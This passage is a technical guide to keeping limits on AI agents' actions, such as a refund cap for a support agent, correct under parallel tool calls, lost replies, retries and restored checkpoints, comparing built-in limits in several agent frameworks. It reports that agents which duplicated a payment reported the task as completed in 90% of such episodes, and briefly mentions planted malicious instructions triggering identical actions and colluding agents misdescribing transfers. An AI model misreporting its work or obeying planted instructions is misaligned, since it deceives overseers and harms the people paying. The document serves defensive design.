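# Keeping Limits on AI Agents' Actions Correct Through Retries, Crashes and Parallel Calls

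## How a limit on an agent's actions loses count

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model itself only produces text, so a developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as a function that looks up an order or one that sends an email, and writes code that runs a tool when the model's output calls for it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives issuing a refund for a lost order as one example of what a tool can do. Developers who give an agent that kind of power often want to limit it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) mentions a procurement agent that may spend at most $500 and an incident agent that may make at most 20 changes to live systems.

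In principle, enforcing such a cap takes one stored count and one comparison, but the count can stop matching what the agent has done when calls run in parallel, networks drop messages or programs crash. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran a spending budget, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended charges. Because Khan looked specifically for failures, the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. Some of the incidents weren't counting errors, since some of the projects had no cap to enforce.

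The example from here on is a customer-support agent for an online shop. It may make at most 10 refunds per session, and it can make up to four tool calls at once. A session is one task from start to finish, including any runs that resume after an interruption and any subagents (helper agents) that the agent starts.

### The path of one refund

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model this message along with the list of tools. The model responds with a tool call: a short piece of structured text that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet. OpenAI breaks the exchange into five steps, and in the middle one the developer's application runs the code, using the model's text as input. A limit can sit at exactly this point, between the model's request and the payment.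 In a simple design, the rest goes like this:

1. The harness asks the limiter, the component that allows or refuses actions, whether one more refund is permitted.
2. The limiter reads the ledger, which is the stored record of what the agent has spent, or set aside to spend, under the limit. The ledger holds 7. Since 7 is less than 10, the limiter allows the refund.
3. The harness sends a request over the network to the payment service, which another company runs.
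4. The payment service pays the customer and sends back a reply.
5. The harness receives the reply, raises the ledger to 8 and passes the result to the model, which writes to the customer.

Each sending of a request to a tool, as in step 3, is an attempt, whether or not it changes anything. Each change in the outside world, such as the payment in step 4, is an effect. When nothing goes wrong, each attempt produces one effect and each effect produces one ledger entry, so there is no need to distinguish the three. But they happen at different times and on different machines. The shop cares about the effects, but the limiter can only read the ledger.

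### Four calls at once

A model can return several tool calls in one response, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* says parallel calls are on by default. It leaves developers to choose whether to run them together or in sequence, but warns that tools with side effects or shared state might be better run in sequence. Running the calls together saves time, with little risk when they only read files or check the weather.

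Suppose the support agent has made 8 refunds when the model returns four refund calls at once. All four calls go through steps 1 and 2 before any of their payments has finished, so each reads 8, passes the check and goes ahead. This brings the session to 12 refunds. Each check read the count correctly, but the count didn't include the refunds the other three calls were about to make.

The ledger's final value depends on how each call updates it. If each call adds one to the current value, the ledger ends at 12, which is the correct count, but the extra refunds have already been made. In this case, *k* simultaneous calls can take the total at most *k* − 1 over the limit, which happens when all *k* pass with one refund remaining. For the support agent, that means up to 13 refunds. If each call instead writes back the value it read plus one, all four write 9, and the limiter will let another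 batch through. In the worst case, every batch of four raises the ledger by only one, and the agent makes 40 refunds before the ledger reaches 10.

Khan reproduced this race with money in place of refunds. Three workers shared a budget of 60 units, each a hundred-thousandth of a dollar. Each worker checked the budget, called a language model at a cost of 23 units, and recorded the cost when the call returned. All three passed the check before any cost was recorded, and together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but the set-up left almost nothing to chance, so the repetition adds little evidence, and Khan presents the result as a demonstration of a mechanism. Khan's tests with other budgets are more informative, because they show that the faulty code overspent exactly when the three calls together cost more than the budget. The same applies to refunds. Four simultaneous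 calls after 6 refunds bring the total to 10, which is within the limit, so a developer who tests the agent only far from its limit will never see the bug.

### A reply that never arrives

The count can go wrong even when the agent makes one refund at a time, with no parallel calls. Suppose the harness sends a refund request, the payment service pays the customer, and the network drops the reply. After some seconds the harness times out and sends the request again. The payment service treats the second request as a new instruction and pays again. This time the reply arrives, and the harness raises the ledger by one. The ledger now shows one refund, but the customer has received two. If this happened with every refund, the agent would reach its limit of 10 after the payment service had paid 20.

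Retrying after a failure is normally useful. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points to techniques, such as Reflexion, that have an agent use feedback from a failure to revise its next attempt. These techniques help when the action failed. But if a payment succeeded and only the response was lost, a retry duplicates the payment.

The harness cannot simply be more careful about which case it is in, because nothing it receives distinguishes them. At least three different histories end in the same silence:

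| What happened | What the harness receives | Refunds paid if it gives up | Refunds paid if it sends again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network dropped the request | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The service paid and the network dropped the reply | Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| The request is still on its way and the service pays later | Nothing | 1 | 2 |

Giving up is wrong in the top row, where the customer gets no refund, and sending again is wrong in the other two. If the harness counts the unanswered request, its ledger is one too high in the top row. If it leaves the request out, the ledger is one too low in the other rows. Waiting longer makes the bottom row less likely but doesn't rule it out. Zhu and Wang point out that whenever the caller stops waiting, it lacks the information to tell whether a payment was made, because it would have seen the same thing either way.

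Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that after a failed connection, the caller may not know whether Stripe received or carried out the request, and that reconnecting does not resolve the uncertainty. Stripe advises retrying with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* notes that a client that never connected can retry with good certainty that it is safe, so the uncertainty arises once the exchange is under way.

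*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent language models on tasks such as billing customers and opening support tickets across six simulated services. The simulator injected faults and kept its own record of what each service had actually done. In some matched pairs of tasks, the same request timed out in both, but the service had carried it out in only one. The agents' first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs. Two runs of an identical task agreed in 82% of cases, so whether the service had carried out the request had no visible effect on what the agents did next.

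An agent can check whether a payment went through before retrying if the service lets it look up past payments. Most of the stronger models in Li's test did this, and when only the reply was lost, the six strongest duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. The two weaker models in the pooled comparison duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. In 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an auditor can't rely on the agent's report to count how many refunds went out.

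### A restored checkpoint

A long task can outlast the process running it, so many harnesses periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of their state from which a new process can resume after a crash. If the refund count is part of that state, loading the checkpoint also restores the old count. Suppose the limit is 10 refunds and the harness saves a checkpoint when the count is 5. The agent makes three more refunds, for a total of 8, and then the machine fails. A new process loads the checkpoint and resets the count to 5, so the agent can make five more refunds, for an actual total of 13.

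How stale a checkpoint can get depends partly on a setting. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three modes that developers can choose from in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The safest mode writes each checkpoint before the next step begins. A faster one writes it while the next step is running, with a small risk that a crash prevents the write. The fastest saves only when the run exits, so a crash partway through loses everything since the start.

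Resuming can also repeat work. A resumed LangGraph run replays steps from an earlier starting point, not from the line of code where it stopped, and reruns any task that had begun but not completed. Some of the five "new" refunds in the example may therefore be second payments to customers who already have their money, in which case the restored count and the duplicated request occur together.

Losing the stored state is worse. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of how the company built its hosted agent service, describes an early design that kept the harness and the session log in one container, a self-contained software environment. When a container failed, the session was lost. If the support agent had kept its count there and restarted after 8 refunds, the count would have returned to zero and the agent could have issued 18 in total. Anthropic later moved the log outside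 the harness, so that a replacement can read it and continue from the last event. Even then, the log may have no event for a refund paid just before the crash.

### Too many refunds, or too few

In all of these failures, the agent's actual effects exceed the limit. The excess, called overshoot, is 2 refunds in the parallel case and 3 after the restored checkpoint. Repairing the effects later does not reduce the overshoot. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged.

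A limit can also cause a false stop, which is the refusal of an action that was within the limit. For example, the shop's developer might respond to duplicate refunds by changing the ledger to count every attempt. If two requests then get lost on the way to the payment service and the harness retries both successfully, the agent will have paid only 8 refunds when the ledger reaches 10. The next customer with a missing parcel will be refused a refund.

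A designer wants the number of effects never to exceed the limit, which computer scientists call a safety property, and wants work that the limit permits to go ahead, which they call a liveness property. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a limiter that refuses everything never exceeds its limit. One of Khan's repaired versions of the three-worker experiment came close to this. It gave each worker a fixed third of the 60-unit budget, or 20 units, but estimated that a call would use 31, so it refused all three workers. A call actually uses 23 units, so two would have fit within the budget.

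Under their stated assumptions, Zhu and Wang's protocol never exceeds the limit, but it guarantees progress only under certain conditions. A worker that has used up its share and is permanently cut off from the others may refuse actions forever. Designers face the same choice between enforcing the limit and allowing progress whenever the limiter cannot reach its ledger. They must decide whether it should then refuse actions (fail closed) or allow them (fail open).

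### One number, many copies

When the support agent has made 8 refunds, the ledger holds one of several records of that count. Each of four parallel calls holds the value it read a moment ago, the last checkpoint holds an older value, and the payment service has its own record of what it paid. Different programs act on these copies without seeing the others. Computer scientists call the problem of keeping the copies close enough that every action is still permitted a consistency problem. Even a small system can have one. Stripe points out that two computers passing messages over a network already form a distributed system, with the same uncertainty about what the other side has done.

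A limit can fail even when every copy of the remaining budget ends up the same, as an example from Zhu and Wang shows. Two workers lose contact with each other while one unit of the budget remains. Each checks its own copy, which reads 1, then spends the unit and writes 0. When the connection returns, a common merge rule keeps the latest write, which is 0 whichever worker wrote last. The stored balance looks valid, but the workers have spent two units when only one was left. To prevent this, before either worker spends the unit, the system must either assign it to one worker alone or have the machines agree on a single order of updates through a consensus procedure.

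## Write the limit as a rule about effects

Before a system can assign one unit of a budget to a worker, its designer has to decide what a unit is. No program can check an instruction such as "don't give away too much". "At most 10 refunds per session" is much closer to a checkable rule, but it leaves open how to count a refund that the bank sends back, two partial refunds on one order, or a session that crashes and resumes. Whoever writes the limiter's code will decide these cases, on purpose or by accident.

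### What to count

A limiter could count several things between the model's output and the customer's bank account:

| Unit | What the limit allows the support agent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model turns (responses from the model) | Ten turns allow up to 40 refunds, because one response can contain four calls | It bounds the length of the task, not the refunds |
| Attempts | Ten attempts allow at most 10 refunds, if each attempt makes one | Retries cause false stops |
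| Requests that the payment service accepts | Ten refunds on their way | Some never reach the customer |
| Effects | Ten refunds paid | The harness may learn of a payment late |
| Money | Any number of refunds, up to a total amount | The limiter must know each amount in advance |

The natural unit for a limit on refunds is the effect, because each refund costs the shop money. The harness can always count the requests it sends instead. If it counts each request before sending it, the count can't fall below the number of refunds, as long as one request makes one refund. But not every tool is limited to one refund per request. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes a dashboard where a user can select many payments and refund them all in one action.

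What counts as an effect also depends on what the limit protects. Model providers charge for each attempt, so in a budget for model calls, every retry is an effect. Khan sorted 110 reports by cause (the 63 incidents plus 47 others, such as requests for a missing cap), and retry loops were the largest group, with 27. The grouping is rough, since two people who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately. A retried refund, by contrast, causes no second payment if the idempotency key works, so it shouldn't use a second unit.

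An accepted refund can still fail. According to Stripe, a refund may wait for the customer to supply bank details, or fail because the customer has closed the account, and the money can take up to 30 days to come back. The session will usually be over by then, so there is little point in giving the unit back. It is simpler to count a refund from the moment the payment service creates it and to keep counting it even if the bank returns the money. If the agent then pays the customer another way, that payment is a new effect. Stripe also allows several refunds on one charge, up to the original amount, so the designer must say whether three partial refunds use one unit or three.

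Some payments fall outside the limit. With bank debits, a customer can receive two credits if the shop issues a refund while the customer's bank is disputing the same charge. The agent makes only the refund, so a limit on its refunds can't prevent the other credit.

### Requests, replies and comparison signs

Small details of a written rule can change what it permits. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a policy engine that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example refund-tool rule written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The stated requirement is to allow refunds of $500 or less, but the rule allows only amounts below $500, so the engine would reject a refund of exactly $500. Cedar also evaluates each request separately and keeps no running total, so this rule would allow any number of $499 refunds.

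In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about what the agent has already done. The history that these rules check contains three kinds of event: requests that the engine authorised, responses from tools that succeeded, and errors. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of a rule that counts the wrong kind. An agent may transfer at most $5,000, and three requests to transfer $2,000 each arrive together. A rule that adds up responses leaves out transfers still in progress, so it allows all three, for a total of $6,000. Adding up requests instead includes those transfers, so the rule stops the third.

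Counting requests closes that gap, but it also counts requests that end in an error, so the agent loses a unit for a transfer that never happened. To return the unit safely, the limiter must track which requests have finished, which are in progress and which have stopped responding.

The comparison sign also determines whether an agent can reach the stated number or must stay below it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes the current request in the count, and its example of a three-transfer limit forbids a call when the count is greater than 3, so the third transfer is allowed. Its example for money forbids a transfer when the total reaches 3,000. A reader might take 3,000 as the permitted maximum, but the rule forbids the third transfer of 1,000.

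### Which actions share one count

Under a limit of 10 refunds per session, a shop's agents can still make 5,000 refunds a day across 500 sessions, and one customer can collect refunds in several of them. The shop can also set a limit per customer and another for the whole company. Each refund then counts against every limit that covers it, and the limiter allows the refund only if it fits within all of them.

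Even a "per session" limit needs a definition of "session". In AWS's engine, the caller supplies the session identifier and a new identifier starts a new count, so AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes two other ways earlier actions can drop out of the count. When someone adds or changes a rule of this kind, the engine ends all open sessions and their replacements start from zero, so an agent that had made 8 refunds could make 10 more. Conditions can also look back at most 24 hours, so if a task waits two days for a customer's reply, actions taken before the wait no longer count.

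Subagents raise the same problem. If the support agent starts three helpers and each has its own limit of 10, the session can make 40 refunds. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires subagents' budgets to add up to no more than their parent's. In 50 trials with three agents that researched a topic and wrote a report, no allocation broke this rule. But one agent still exceeded its own budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for model use), consuming 56,000 before the system halted it. Zhu and Wang point out that the monitor in *Agent Contracts* checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how many tokens it used.

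### The rule as a formula

At any moment, each refund that the limiter has allowed belongs to one of three groups. It is spent if the harness knows that the payment service made it. It is reserved if the limiter has set a unit aside and the harness has yet to send the request or is still waiting for the reply. It is unknown if the request timed out, or a process crashed, and nobody can tell whether the payment happened. The rule is:

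> spent + reserved + unknown ≤ limit, at every moment

Suppose the limiter sets a unit aside before each request leaves, each unit covers at most one payment, and the agent has no other way to pay. Then every refund that has happened is in one of the three groups, so the number of refunds can't exceed the groups' sum. The shop can read that sum from its ledger, which gives it an upper limit on payments even though it can't observe them directly.

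Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) prove a version of this for money in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Their system records an amount in a ledger for each payment before it asks the provider for a payment instruction with a spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. The amount charged for each payment is at most the card's limit, which is at most the amount in the ledger. Total charges therefore can't exceed the ledger's total, which the rule keeps within the budget. If the ledger recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, some cards would be in use with no entry to cover them. Some providers let a charge exceed the card's limit by a small tolerance, which the ledger entry must then include.

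For the support agent, the four simultaneous calls after 8 refunds now go as follows:

| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Unknown | Total | Another refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight refunds paid, none in progress | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Allowed |
| Four calls arrive; the limiter reserves two units and refuses two calls | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Refused |
| One payment succeeds and the other request times out | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Refused |
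| The payment service establishes that the missing refund did not happen and cannot happen later | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Allowed |

If the missing refund turns out to have gone through, the last row reads 10 spent and the session has used its limit.

The rule includes the words "at every moment" because the limiter can prevent a refund only before the harness sends it, and nobody knows in advance which moment will be the last. The words are useful even though the number of refunds paid only rises, so a session that ends with 10 or fewer never had more. A crash can end the session while requests are still on their way, and the payment service may pay them afterwards. If the ledger already includes those requests, the late payments stay within the limit even though the limiter is no longer running. Ciliberto and colleagues prove this for charges that arrive after a contract closes, provided that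 nobody can issue new payment instructions and the provider respects the old limits.

A check at the end misses more violations when the limited quantity can fall. If the limit is on money outstanding, an agent could exceed it by $2,000 at noon and recover the money by evening, and the closing balance would still be within the limit. Zhu and Wang require their bound to hold for every prefix of a run (its history up to any point), and they account for a later repair as a separate effect.

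Some limits need less care. Privy, a provider of digital wallets, updates its running totals only after signing a request. It warns in its documentation that several simultaneous requests may all pass before it records any of them, and describes the feature as meant for "disaster prevention". Such a limit may be enough to stop a runaway agent, where a small excess does little harm. A designer who accepts overshoot should still write down how much. If a counter adds one after each refund and at most four calls run at once, the total can overshoot the threshold by at most three, so a threshold of 7 keeps the total to 10. But an agent that makes one refund at a time would then stop at 7, and the calculation doesn't allow for lost replies.

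### When a count is too crude

A limit on the number of refunds treats a $5 refund and a $900 refund as equal. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which differ greatly in how much money the buyer can get back. If each counts as one action, a limit strict enough to make contracts safe also blocks harmless drafts.

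They instead charge each action for the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so the charge is a quantile of its distribution. At the 95% level, the remaining loss will stay below the charge in 95% of cases. In their simulation, a buyer loses 25% of a purchase's value on average after recovery, but the 95% charge is 52%. A $15,000 purchase therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although the expected loss is $3,750. The system allows an action only if its charge, added to all reserved and committed charges, stays within the budgets for the agent, its workflow and the whole company. Prices come from a trusted service, so an agent can't make an action cheaper by describing it differently.

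The simulation had 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000 under its own rate limit. The company tolerated $250,000 of unrecoverable loss per trading day. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, a price alert made every agent a hundred times more likely to buy. With only the per-action checks, the system approved every purchase, and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, losses reached 48 times the tolerance, which follows from the set-up because there were 20 times as many agents. The simulation shows that every agent can obey its own limit while the company's losses grow with the number of agents.

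The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs. Losses settled at about 0.48 of the tolerance because the charges were roughly twice the average loss. When attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the per-action checks, the budget admitted only $459,000, however finely they split it, because the charges for the pieces added up to the same total.

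Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which also counts effects, but only after they happen. It halts all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When observation lagged by 50 time steps, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as bad as with no breaker, because the burst of buying was over by the time the losses were observed.

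The budget achieved its result by refusing work. It let through all the routine purchases before the burst but only 14% of those in the burst, and once the day's budget had gone, it blocked ordinary purchases too until the next day. Doubling the budget admitted more of the burst, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also let a separate authority approve exceptions, which they recorded apart from the budget.)

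These results come from a simulation whose designers set the charges to match the losses. The budget guarantees that total charges stay within the limit, but real losses do so only if the charges are right. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs when the charges were half what they should have been, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable.

Charges that are accurate under normal conditions can also be too low in a crisis. In one test, the event that triggered the burst also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%. The average purchase then lost 75% of its value, but the ledger charged only 52%. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed a safe total. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system detected the change almost at once. With a delay of five time steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39%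 of runs.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether real agents act together in this way. When runs had the same malicious instruction planted in material the agents read, an average of 84% took the same external action. This supports the assumption that a shared trigger produces a burst of similar actions. It doesn't show how much money anyone could recover afterwards, which the prices depend on.

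Pricing helps most when actions differ. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, the priced budget let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, but this fell to 1.2 times as the types of purchase became more alike. The support agent's refunds are all of one type, and the shop can seldom get the money back, so the charge for each would be close to its full amount. If the shop's orders cost roughly the same, a plain count is enough. If they range from $5 to $900, the shop should add a limit on total money, using the same formula.

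### The refund agent's limit, written out

The specification below assumes orders of similar value, so it limits only the number of refunds.

| Item | Rule for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Limit | 10 |
| Unit | One refund that the payment service creates, whatever its amount |
| Partial refunds | Each uses one unit, even on the same order |
| Retries | Sending the same refund again uses no further unit |
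| Refunds that fail later | A refund that the bank returns stays in the count; a replacement payment uses a new unit |
| Scope | One session, including resumed runs and all subagents |
| Session identifier | The harness sets it, and a resumed run keeps it; neither the model nor the customer can change it |
| Condition | Spent + reserved + unknown ≤ 10 at every moment |
| Check before each refund | Allow the refund only if spent + reserved + unknown + 1 ≤ 10, and reserve the unit in the same step |
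| Unknown outcomes | They stay in the count until the payment service establishes what happened |
| Overshoot | None |
| False stops | Acceptable; the agent passes the customer to a member of staff |
| Not covered | Refunds that staff make by hand, and credits that a customer's bank issues in a dispute |

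## Check what the built-in limits count

The main agent frameworks already have settings that stop an agent when a count reaches a maximum, and the shop's developer may hope to use one instead of writing a limiter. None of the settings described here counts refunds paid. One comes close, but most, if set to 10, would let the support agent make far more than 10 refunds.

For any built-in limit, an auditor should ask what it counts, when the check runs, what happens to work in progress, whether a resumed run keeps the count, whether subagents share it, and what the agent does after reaching the limit.

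### Tool calls, steps and turns

LangChain's tool-call limit is the closest to the shop's rule. A developer can apply it to one named tool, so it can count refund calls and ignore order look-ups. The shop needs a thread limit, which covers a whole conversation and requires a checkpointer, the component that saves the agent's state. A run limit starts again with each user message, so a customer who sent three messages could collect 30 refunds under a run limit of 10.

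The limiter also appears to check the count early enough to handle parallel calls. Supermodel Tools' *ToolCallLimitMiddleware Class*, a published copy of LangChain's code, has a method named "after_model", which suggests the check runs after the model replies and before any tool starts. If the limit is 10 and four refund calls arrive when the count is 8, the limiter should let two through and block two.

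However, the limiter counts calls, and a call isn't always one refund. A refund that fails still uses up a call. LangChain's separate retry feature also tries a failing tool call up to three times in total by default. The retries happen after the limiter has counted the call, so 10 counted calls can become 30 requests to the payment service.

A restart also affects the two counts differently. Supermodel Tools' *tool_call_limit.py*, another copy of the code, marks the run count as a type of value that LangGraph never saves in a checkpoint, according to LangChain's *untracked_value*. A run restored after a crash therefore probably starts its run count from zero. The thread count isn't marked this way. In the JavaScript version, LangChain counts the tool calls in the entire message history, so a developer who also uses LangChain's summarisation feature, which compresses older messages, should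 test that the count doesn't fall when summarisation runs.

LangGraph's recursion limit is much looser. LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of functions, such as one that calls the model and one that runs the tools. The limit counts passes over these functions, which LangChain calls super-steps, and functions that run in parallel share a step. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, answered from the source code that a round of tool calls counts as one step however many calls it contains, and estimated that the run took about 33 to 35 steps.

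By the formula in that answer, a limit of 10 steps allows a basic agent five model calls with four rounds of tools between them. If the agent issues four refunds per round, it can issue 16 in total. Code unrelated to refunds also affects how many the limit allows. If the developer adds a function that runs before each model call, such as one that writes a log, a limit of 50 allows only 16 model calls instead of the basic agent's 25.

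A run that reaches the recursion limit ends with an error, but if it has a checkpointer, the caller can resume it under a higher limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* recommends a higher limit for complex graphs that reach the default naturally, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. That is reasonable for a setting meant to catch infinite loops, but a refund limit offers little protection if any caller can raise it.

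OpenAI and Anthropic both limit turns in their toolkits for building agents, so a limit of 10 could still allow 40 refunds if the agent issues four in each turn. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the program raises an exception when a run exceeds its turn limit, unless the developer supplies a substitute final answer. If one agent hands the conversation to another, the second agent continues the same loop and turn count. A follow-up message from the customer starts a new run, and the developer passes in a limit again.

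Stopping at a turn limit can also hide what the agent has done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported that they couldn't retrieve the last tool result after the exception, even though some of the work seemed complete. For the support agent, that result could be a refund confirmation, so the refund tool itself should write to the ledger without waiting for the run to end normally.

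Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has no turn limit unless the developer sets one. The limit counts only turns in which the model uses tools, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. When a developer streams messages into a session, a message still waiting when the limit is reached starts a new turn and resets the count. The SDK runs a developer's own tools one at a time by default, which prevents the race between refund calls in the same response. Marking a tool as read-only allows it to run in parallel, so a developer should never mark a refund tool as read-only to gain speed.

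### Limits on the cost of the model

Dollar limits in agent products usually cap what the developer pays for the model, not what the agent pays to customers. Processing a $900 refund costs about the same in model use as processing a $5 one, so a $2 budget puts almost no limit on how much money the support agent can give away.

The Claude Agent SDK checks its budget limit against a cost estimate that it calculates on the developer's side. In the SDK's Python reference, Anthropic warns that the estimate can pass the limit and advises leaving headroom. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set the equivalent option in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to $0.05 and asked for a 5,000-word essay, which cost $0.152. Ozmen attributes this to the check running between turns, which lets one long response finish whatever it costs. The result comes from a single test but fits Anthropic's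 warning.

Subagents' spending counts towards this budget. Once it runs out, recent versions of Anthropic's software don't start new subagents and stop those still running in the background. But the budget covers only the current call to the SDK, so spending from before a resume doesn't count. A session with a $5 budget that resumes twice can spend about $15 in total.

Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps its count when a session pauses. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a running total of the cost of model use at list prices, web searches and running time. The service checks this total before each model request and pauses the session once the total reaches the budget. Requests in progress still finish, so a session capped at 50 cents might pause at 53 cents. The session's threads (its parallel lines of work) share the budget, and each can exceed it by at most one request. To continue,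 the developer must remove the budget or set one above the amount already spent.

A paused session can still finish some actions. It accepts results from tools that are already running and a person's approval of a tool call that was waiting for one, so a refund awaiting approval when the money runs out may still go ahead. A developer can also set a budget on a deployment, which starts many sessions, but the service copies that budget to each session. With a $20 budget, 100 sessions can spend $2,000 in total.

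Khan measured what happens when developers use step or turn limits to control spending, as some users in the incident reports did. Khan recreated a retry loop from one of those reports with a budget of $0.0054. Under limits on steps, iterations or turns, agents in LangGraph and two similar frameworks spent up to 1,395% of the budget with an Anthropic model, whose responses were longer. Tools that tracked dollars overspent less, but they let through one call too many because they checked after each call returned. The exact percentages depend on the tiny budget and the step limits Khan chose, but the same problem would arise with any budget because a step has no fixed price.

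A spending limit on a whole model-provider account is even further from the shop's rule. It adds up model charges across every agent that uses the account, so one runaway session can use up money that the others need. But the provider enforces the limit on its own servers, so a bug in the harness can't bypass it. Khan recommends Amazon's version to developers who work within one Amazon account. It can revoke access to the models automatically, but Khan notes that it can't give each agent in a session its own budget or add up spending across several providers.

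### The limits compared

"Not stated" marks a question that the company leaves open in the guide to that limit.

| Limit | What it counts | When the check runs | Work in progress | After a resume | Subagents | When reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain tool-call limit | Calls to one tool, or to all tools | After the model replies and before tools run, judging by the code | Excess calls never start | Thread count continues with a checkpointer; run count restarts with each user message | Not stated | By default, the model gets an error message and continues |
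| LangGraph recursion limit | Super-steps | After each step, according to a forum answer | Current step finishes, according to the same answer | Caller can set a higher limit; whether the count restarts is not stated | Not stated | Error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK turn limit | Model responses, each with its tool calls | On each pass through the loop | Not stated | Not stated | Shared after a handoff; not stated for agents used as tools | Exception, or the developer's substitute answer |
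| Claude Agent SDK turn limit | Responses that use tools | Between turns | Not stated | Restarts for a message left waiting; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Error result |
| Claude Agent SDK budget | Estimated cost of model use | Between turns, according to Ozmen | The cost can pass the limit; background subagents stop | Earlier spending doesn't count | Shared | Error result |
| Anthropic session budget | Models, searches and running time at list prices | Before each model request | Model requests finish | Earlier spending counts | Shared by all threads | Session pauses |

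A built-in limit's behaviour can also change between versions. LangChain's tool-call limit has an option that ends the run when the agent reaches the limit. According to LangChain's guide, this option fails with an error if calls to other tools are pending. According to its reference, which appears to be newer, the option skips those calls with an explanation. A developer who relies on this behaviour should test the installed version.

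For the refund agent, the best available setting is LangChain's thread limit on the refund tool, which could back up a limiter that follows the specification. In the Claude Agent SDK, the developer would have to write the whole check. It could go in a hook that runs before a tool executes and can reject the call. The SDK also has a permission callback, a function it calls when a tool needs approval, but it skips the callback for tools the developer has approved in advance. If the refund tool were approved in advance, a limiter in the callback would not run for refunds.

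### Retries at several layers

Several parts of an agent system may each repeat a failed request. The network library may retry, and so may the agent framework and the platform that restarts crashed runs. If each attempt by an outer layer sets off a full series of attempts by the layer inside it, the maximums multiply:

> maximum attempts = attempts at layer 1 × attempts at layer 2 × … × attempts at layer *n*

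Restate's *Retries & Error Handling* describes a case in which two layers of retries multiply. Restate is a platform that records a program's progress and repeats failed steps. Developers can use it with the Vercel AI SDK, a toolkit that also retries model calls. When Restate allows 3 attempts and the toolkit's retry setting is 2, Restate gives the total as 3 × 2, or up to 6 attempts.

That figure depends on what "maxRetries" means. Restate counts the toolkit's value of 2 as two attempts. If it means two retries after a first attempt, as LangChain's similar setting does, each of Restate's 3 attempts makes 3 calls, for a total of 9. An auditor can check this by making a test service fail every time and counting the requests it receives.

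Restate's case concerns model calls, where each extra attempt uses tokens, but the same multiplication applies to refunds. Suppose the shop uses LangChain's limit of 10 tool calls with its default of three attempts per call, and the payment library also makes three attempts. The payment service could receive 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 requests while the limiter counts 10. This would happen only if every attempt appeared to fail. But a request can succeed and still appear to fail if its reply is lost, so without an idempotency key, each of the 90 requests could issue a refund.

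The model can also retry a failed tool call, and no retry setting controls this. LangChain and the Vercel toolkit can both turn a tool's error into a message to the model, which may then call the tool again. LangChain's limiter counts these new calls because they pass through the model, but it doesn't count retries that happen without the model.

The simplest setup lets one layer retry refunds and limits the others to a single attempt. The developer should also check the defaults, because some allow unlimited retries. Restate's add-on for LangChain, for example, retries failed model calls indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit.

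Restate retries temporary errors, such as network failures, but not errors that the developer marks as terminal, a category meant for cases such as broken business rules. The limiter's refusal of the eleventh refund belongs in that category. If the limiter reports it as an ordinary error, Restate will keep retrying a refund that the rule forbids.

### Alerts and limits that stop work

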